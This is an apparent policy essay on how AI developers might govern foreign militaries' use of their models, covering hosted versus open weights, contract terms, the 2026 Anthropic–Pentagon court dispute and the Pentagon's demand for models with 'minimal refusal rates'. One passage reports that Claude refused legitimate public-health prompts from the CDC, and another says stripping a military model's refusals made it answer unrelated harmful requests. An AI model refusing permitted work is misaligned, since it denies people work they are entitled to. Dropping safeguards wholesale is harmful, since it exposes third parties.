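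Anthropic's response to the US government in June 2026 showed how complete this control is. Two of its models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), whereas Iran's F-14s kept flying for decades.

The same episode gives ministries a strong reason to avoid hosted models. The British army could lose a hosted model because of an unrelated dispute between Washington and an American company. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concludes that allies will have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases" on the most advanced AI. A developer that wants military customers to accept hosting has to limit its own power to cut them off, and may have to admit that it can't stop its government from doing so.

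### Proposals for allied access

A Chicago Policy Review article proposes that the United States agree on rules with its allies in advance. The rules would treat hosted access separately from transfers of model weights, and set criteria for which capabilities each ally gets and when Washington may withdraw them. Allies with better access would accept common security standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers. The proposal's weak point is credibility, because Washington would be promising not to use a power it has just shown it has. The article warns that unpredictable restrictions would push allies to build their own systems or turn to China.

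*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible joint project in which the United States and its allies train a leading model together. The project could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country to fine-tune for local use. An international agency would monitor these organisations to prevent copying and some dangerous kinds of fine-tuning, much as inspectors monitor low-enriched uranium at power stations. But uranium is hard to make and inspectors can weigh it, whereas one undetected copy of the weights is enough to defeat the system. Every additional site also gives spies another target. The paper notes that AI companies had not reached the third of five security levels on a widely cited scale, and that stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

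Some of the paper's ideas for controlling chips would help with models too. A chip could need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, which would be the nearest equivalent to a weapon's need for spare parts. The time a chip takes to answer a signal could also show whether it is still roughly where it should be. According to the paper, these features need further research and development.

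IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends serving countries that are not close allies through cloud services run by American companies. This would keep the weights under American control, but customers may not want it. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, finds that many foreign markets now favour open-weight models because customers can run and adapt them locally without depending on one supplier.

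American policy on this is unclear. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not published its new framework for advanced models, and that it was uncertain whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Proposals for verification and developer duties

Proposals for verifying military AI between rival states would require much more openness. Help Net Security describes a plan in which countries would agree to share some weights, code, training data and logs, with privacy protections, and to monitor the computing power that each uses for military AI. The main obstacle it identifies is that weights give off no signal of what a model will do comparable to a missile's neutron signature, which let inspectors under a Cold War treaty tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one.

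*The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out a further problem with monitoring computing power. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of weights, on modest hardware, and a limit based on computing power would miss them. The paper proposes judging systems by how they perform and how people use them. This would measure danger better, but it requires the access that armies are least willing to give.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, would concentrate on data, because it determines what an AI system learns to do. They suggest restricting the sale of data that supports military surveillance and targeting, and argue that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models altogether. Their proposal directly addresses whom a model is tuned to find, but export rules on data can't cover pictures that an army takes with its own drones. Separation would also deprive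 armed forces of the general ability that makes commercial models attractive, and a foreign ministry could get around it by downloading open weights.

Governments could also impose duties on whoever fine-tunes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls it sensible to start with the original developers, which generally have more resources, while monitoring the companies that modify their models. Duties on the fine-tuner could work for a defence contractor in the regulator's own country, but no regulator can impose them on a foreign defence ministry, so the developer has to negotiate them.

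### What a contract could require on each route

| Route | Terms a developer could ask for | How it could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | None for the download itself; in return for technical support, a list of derivatives and their test results | It depends on the ministry's reports |
| Licensed weights on ordinary computers | A register of copies and derivatives with their hashes, tests after each tuning, prompt reports of losses, and the same terms for every contractor | Visits to declared machines, and a different mark in each site's copy |
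| Licensed weights on secure hardware | All of the above, plus sealed machines, tuning only inside the protected area and a new key for each transfer | Attestation reports, backed by physical checks of the seals |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Tests before each version goes live, logs kept for an agreed period, and written rules for suspension | The host's own records |
| Distillation | A ban in the terms of service on training other models with the answers | Patterns in the requests; the developer has no right to inspect the new model |

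Developers can still help outsiders monitor open models by publishing a fingerprint and a set of safety tests with the weights. Anyone who obtained a tuned version could then check its origin and behaviour. Governments need other tools to control the models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after the weights are published if they apply at the right chokepoints.

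An expiry date is the hardest term to negotiate for delivered weights, since no army wants a key that could lapse in wartime. A key that lasts a year and extends automatically if the country comes under attack would be easier to accept. The developer couldn't stop an abuse quickly, but it could eventually end the model's use unless the ministry had broken the hardware's security.

The parties also have to decide who inspects. A ministry is unlikely to let a foreign company's engineers into a classified site, but it might admit cleared officials from the exporting government, who could run the developer's tests and report only whether each model passed. The developer would then depend on its government to report when an ally's model failed, and the American record in Yemen is not encouraging.

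## Should a developer keep a say over another country's military use?

A developer can more easily defend a short list of forbidden uses, agreed before it hands over a model, than a right to approve or stop operations during a war. Many governments object even to such a list, and some critics think AI companies shouldn't supply armed forces at all. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought two of the opposing views before American courts. The Pentagon is a domestic customer, so the dispute is only an indirect guide to what a developer may ask of a foreign military.

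### The case for limits set by the developer

Anthropic holds that a company which can foresee serious harm from its model shares responsibility for that harm and should keep some limits, even for a military customer. Its best argument is that the developer has trained and tested the model, so it usually knows better than the customer where the model fails. In a January 2026 email, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits he wanted came from understanding how the models behave, and that he was not second-guessing how it ran its operations. Judge Rita Lin quotes the email in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute.

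By then Anthropic was defending only two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a problem that a better model could solve. Its objection to surveillance was that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and more capable models would make that worse.

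OpenAI accepts part of this view. It announced similar limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a public statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, it said it protects these limits through its control over model deployment, its contract terms, and cleared staff who work alongside officials.

Anthropic had no such control. Lin found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its two limits by technical means, or change a model after delivering it. A developer in that position has made its objection clear but may never learn if the customer ignores it.

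### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

President Trump and his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, hold that the commander-in-chief, not "unelected tech executives," decides how American forces fight, within the law. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company, who may also change the company's rules whenever he likes. An army also can't make plans that depend on software whose maker might object to a lawful operation.

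Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, puts the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a company takes the business, becomes essential to military operations and still reserves control over lawful uses.

Some of Hegseth's critics share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, wants stronger safeguards on military AI but doesn't want companies to set them. She told The Intercept, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), that decisions about targeting and guardrails in war are ultimately obligations of the state. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the think tank Center for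 American Progress, asks legislators to write limits into the annual defence bill. Those limits would have a democratic basis that company policies lack, but passing them would take time, and Congress may choose not to act.

Amodei agrees that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is over the terms of sale. A government's authority over its army does not normally include a right to buy whatever it wants on its own terms, and "lawful" is a weak standard where the law hasn't been updated for the technology.

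### How the Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to agree.

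If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the move was unprecedented, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

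The official reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

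Lin described this as an offer to be flexible and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted wider control over operations. Even so, the offer is the most damaging point against the company, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

Michael's last complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The Pentagon took the executive's question as a sign of disloyalty, but a company has to ask such questions to learn how a customer uses its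 model.

### What the courts decided

Because Hegseth had used two laws, two courts reviewed the designations, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation set aside | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
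| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not with a model it has already delivered | Yes, through the training of each new version |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

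The courts were partly describing different periods. Lin found that a delivered model is static, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever, and that Anthropic decides how the next one behaves. Both are accurate. A developer may have no control over the model a military already has but still have a great deal of control over the version it will need next year.

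Lin also found signs that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. The appeals court deferred more to Hegseth. The majority wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

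Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Neither court held that a developer must accept every lawful use, and Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. The courts disagreed about how far the government may go against a company that refuses. A company that refuses a use on principle can ordinarily expect to lose that customer, but losing every customer that also works for the Pentagon could ruin it.

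On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Someone can oppose the designation without wanting companies to limit what armies do.

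The Pentagon quickly reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to use their models on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). These agreements make it hard to believe that Anthropic ever held a veto over American operations. They also show that one developer's refusal achieves little when its competitors will take the work.

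### The Pentagon's request to OpenAI

A developer can influence a military through the refusals it trains into a model, as well as through its usage policy. Those refusals affect every request, whatever the contract permits. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic arranged suitable access.

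The Pentagon wanted fewer such refusals. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received a document that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon says none of its active contracts with the company contain the phrase.

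A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final version. The February 27 agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The evidence therefore shows what the Pentagon asked for, but leaves some doubt about whether the final agreement included it.

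Even if OpenAI turned it down, the Pentagon's request shows the problem with asking for a minimal refusal rate. That standard doesn't distinguish a medic's question about nerve gas from a request to help target a hospital, and a model can meet it by answering both. When EdgeRunner removed its military model's refusals, the model also became much more willing to answer harmful requests unrelated to war. The Pentagon could have asked for a model that reliably performs a list of lawful tasks, which would have met its stated need and left other refusals in place.

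Other developers have already given up some control over military use. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from the models themselves, while OpenAI supplied ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. A foreign defense ministry that holds a model's weights can train away the refusals itself, without asking the developer.

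### What changes when the customer is foreign

Hegseth's argument for democratic control is weaker when a foreign ministry makes it. German voters choose the government that commands the German army, but that gives the government no authority over what a Californian company sells. Hegseth could threaten to compel Anthropic under American law, but a German defence minister has no comparable power, so an American developer is freer to refuse or attach conditions. If the foreign government is not elected, the only part of the argument that still applies is that states generally run their own armies.

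"Any lawful use" is also harder to interpret in a foreign contract. The Pentagon meant American law, which Anthropic's lawyers know and American courts can apply. A foreign ministry would mean its own law, which might allow it to read every citizen's messages. A developer that accepts the phrase should at least require uses to comply with international law too.

Anthropic's surveillance limit would be of little use in a contract with a foreign military because it protects Americans, whom most foreign armies have little interest in watching. If a contract with a foreign defense ministry protected residents of that ministry's country instead, it would still leave out people across the border or under occupation. A developer has to decide whether it objects to mass surveillance of anyone or only of its own country's citizens.

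The limit on autonomous weapons is easier to extend to other countries, because a model that can't reliably choose targets for the American army can't do so for the Danish army either. But fine-tuning weakens the developer's claim to know best how reliable the model is. Suppose the Danish army trains the model on 50,000 pictures from its own drones and reports that it now makes 90% fewer errors. The developer tested a different version, so it can't tell whether the report is right unless the Danes share their results.

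A foreign customer also depends on both the developer and the developer's government, and an ally may trust one but not the other.

### Buyers who want no foreign veto

Many defence ministries therefore conclude that they cannot rely on a model for their country's defence if a foreign company or government can change it or cut it off. Michael made a similar argument for the Pentagon when he objected to operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The American government can regulate, sue and perhaps compel Anthropic. If it still thinks depending on the company is too dangerous, a ministry with none of those powers has even more reason to worry.

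This worry came true in June 2026, when a US licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, though US allies had done nothing to cause the shutdown.

Several buyers had turned to suppliers outside the United States before the cut-off. France's defence ministry and Singapore's defence laboratory had chosen Mistral. Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and software, announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2025. Canada's government signed an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto developer, in August 2025, but it mainly concerned public services, so it is weaker evidence of what armies want.

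Other buyers still choose American suppliers but try to limit their dependence on them. A NATO agency bought Google's disconnected cloud, and in 2025 the alliance bought from Palantir a version of Maven, an American system that helps commanders find targets. These customers seem to care less about a supplier's nationality than about whether the system keeps working if the supplier leaves.

A national supplier reduces the risk but doesn't end it. Few countries have a company like Mistral. For Singapore, Mistral is a foreign company subject to French export law. The chips for training large models also usually come from American companies. Relying on a domestic developer removes an outside check, as the policy intends, and this protects a government that commits atrocities as well as one that is defending itself.

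### Open release as national strategy

Meta addresses the buyers' worry by giving them the weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that closing American models would mainly hurt the United States and its allies, because rivals are good at stealing models, which fit on a portable drive.

The argument for open release is strongest when release is compared with withholding the model. If China's army can use a Chinese model of similar quality, an American release adds little to its strength. Good Chinese models have appeared since ChatBIT's developers used an old Llama model. An American release may also persuade dozens of other countries to build on American software instead of Chinese.

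The comparison changes if the new model is far better than anything already available, because releasing it gives rivals something they could not easily get elsewhere. The risk of theft is a poor reason to release it, since rivals who could download the model might have failed to steal it. An ally may also want the strongest model, which the developer is least likely to publish. Above all, the argument is about the advantage of the developer's country, not the protection of civilians whom an ally attacks with the model. The developer can't take the weights back when it learns of such an attack. Meta's exceptions for allies don't change this, because they grant permission without adding a way to withdraw it.

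### Refusing to supply armed forces

Other people think developers should not do military work at all. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone video, because they did not want Google to help wage war. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons. For different reasons, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker make the related suggestion of separating military AI from commercial models.

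The employees' position is consistent and easier to monitor than a list of exceptions. A general-purpose model that translates documents for an army can also sort intercepted calls and rank targets, so a developer that supplies it for one purpose has largely supplied it for the others. Developers may also loosen their limits over time for money. The Intercept notes that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024 and that Google dropped its own pledge a year later. Both now hold Pentagon contracts. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that companies that announced firm limits on autonomous weapons had already signed contracts to help build "autonomous systems" for the military. Anthropic was one of them, although autonomous systems are not necessarily weapons.

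But those reversals also show that abstaining can be as easy to abandon as any other company policy. A developer that refuses all armies treats an invaded country like its invader and leaves the market to companies with fewer scruples. Abstaining is barely possible for a developer that publishes its weights, since any army can download them.

### An ally defending itself and an ally accused of atrocities

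Suppose an ally asks for help tuning a model to sort drone footage. In one case, the ally is repelling an invasion and obeys the law of war. In the other, UN investigators have credible evidence that the ally's forces deliberately attack hospitals.

| Position | Ally fighting lawfully | Ally credibly accused of atrocities |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps limits | Reasonable if the army knows them before it relies on the model; calls for permission during battle could cost lives | Gives the developer grounds to stop targeting work, provided it can detect the use and act |
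| Elected governments decide | Persuasive, because leaders who answer to voters weigh the risks | Weak, because the accused government would judge its own conduct |
| The buyer must control its model | Persuasive, because a cut-off could lose a battle | The same control shields the abuse from outside pressure |
| The developer releases the weights | The ally gets the model at once and nobody can withdraw it | So does the unit that attacks hospitals |
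| The developer refuses all armies | Withholds help from people with a right to defend themselves | Keeps the developer out of the crime, though another company may step in |

No position does well in both columns without qualification. Limits set by the developer come closest because a contract can treat the two armies differently, but someone then has to decide which kind of army each one is.

The developer's own government is an unreliable judge. It may keep accepting an ally's promises even when it suspects unlawful attacks, as the Biden administration did over Gaza. Companies are unreliable too, because they lack intelligence services, want the revenue, and may respond more to public anger than to evidence. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 only after journalists had done most of the investigating. A developer's decision would be more defensible if its contract named outside findings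 that trigger a suspension, such as a report by UN investigators or an order from an international court, so that the decision didn't depend only on its politics or its sales team. Continuing targeting work despite such findings would also increase the developer's legal risk of complicity.

The harm a mistake could cause also matters. If the developer wrongly suspends an army under attack, soldiers and civilians may die within days. If it wrongly keeps helping an army that attacks hospitals, the harm is just as real, but the victims have no contract with the company and no way to complain to it. Suspending only the targeting model, while keeping the translation and medical supply models running, reduces the harm from the first mistake without making the second more likely.

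A country can be fighting a lawful war of defence while one of its units tortures prisoners. A developer that can only supply the whole ministry or nobody must then either keep helping that unit or stop helping the entire army, and one that has already published the weights can't withdraw them from anyone. A contract that names the units and uses it covers would let a developer cut off the unit that tortures and keep helping the rest of the army.
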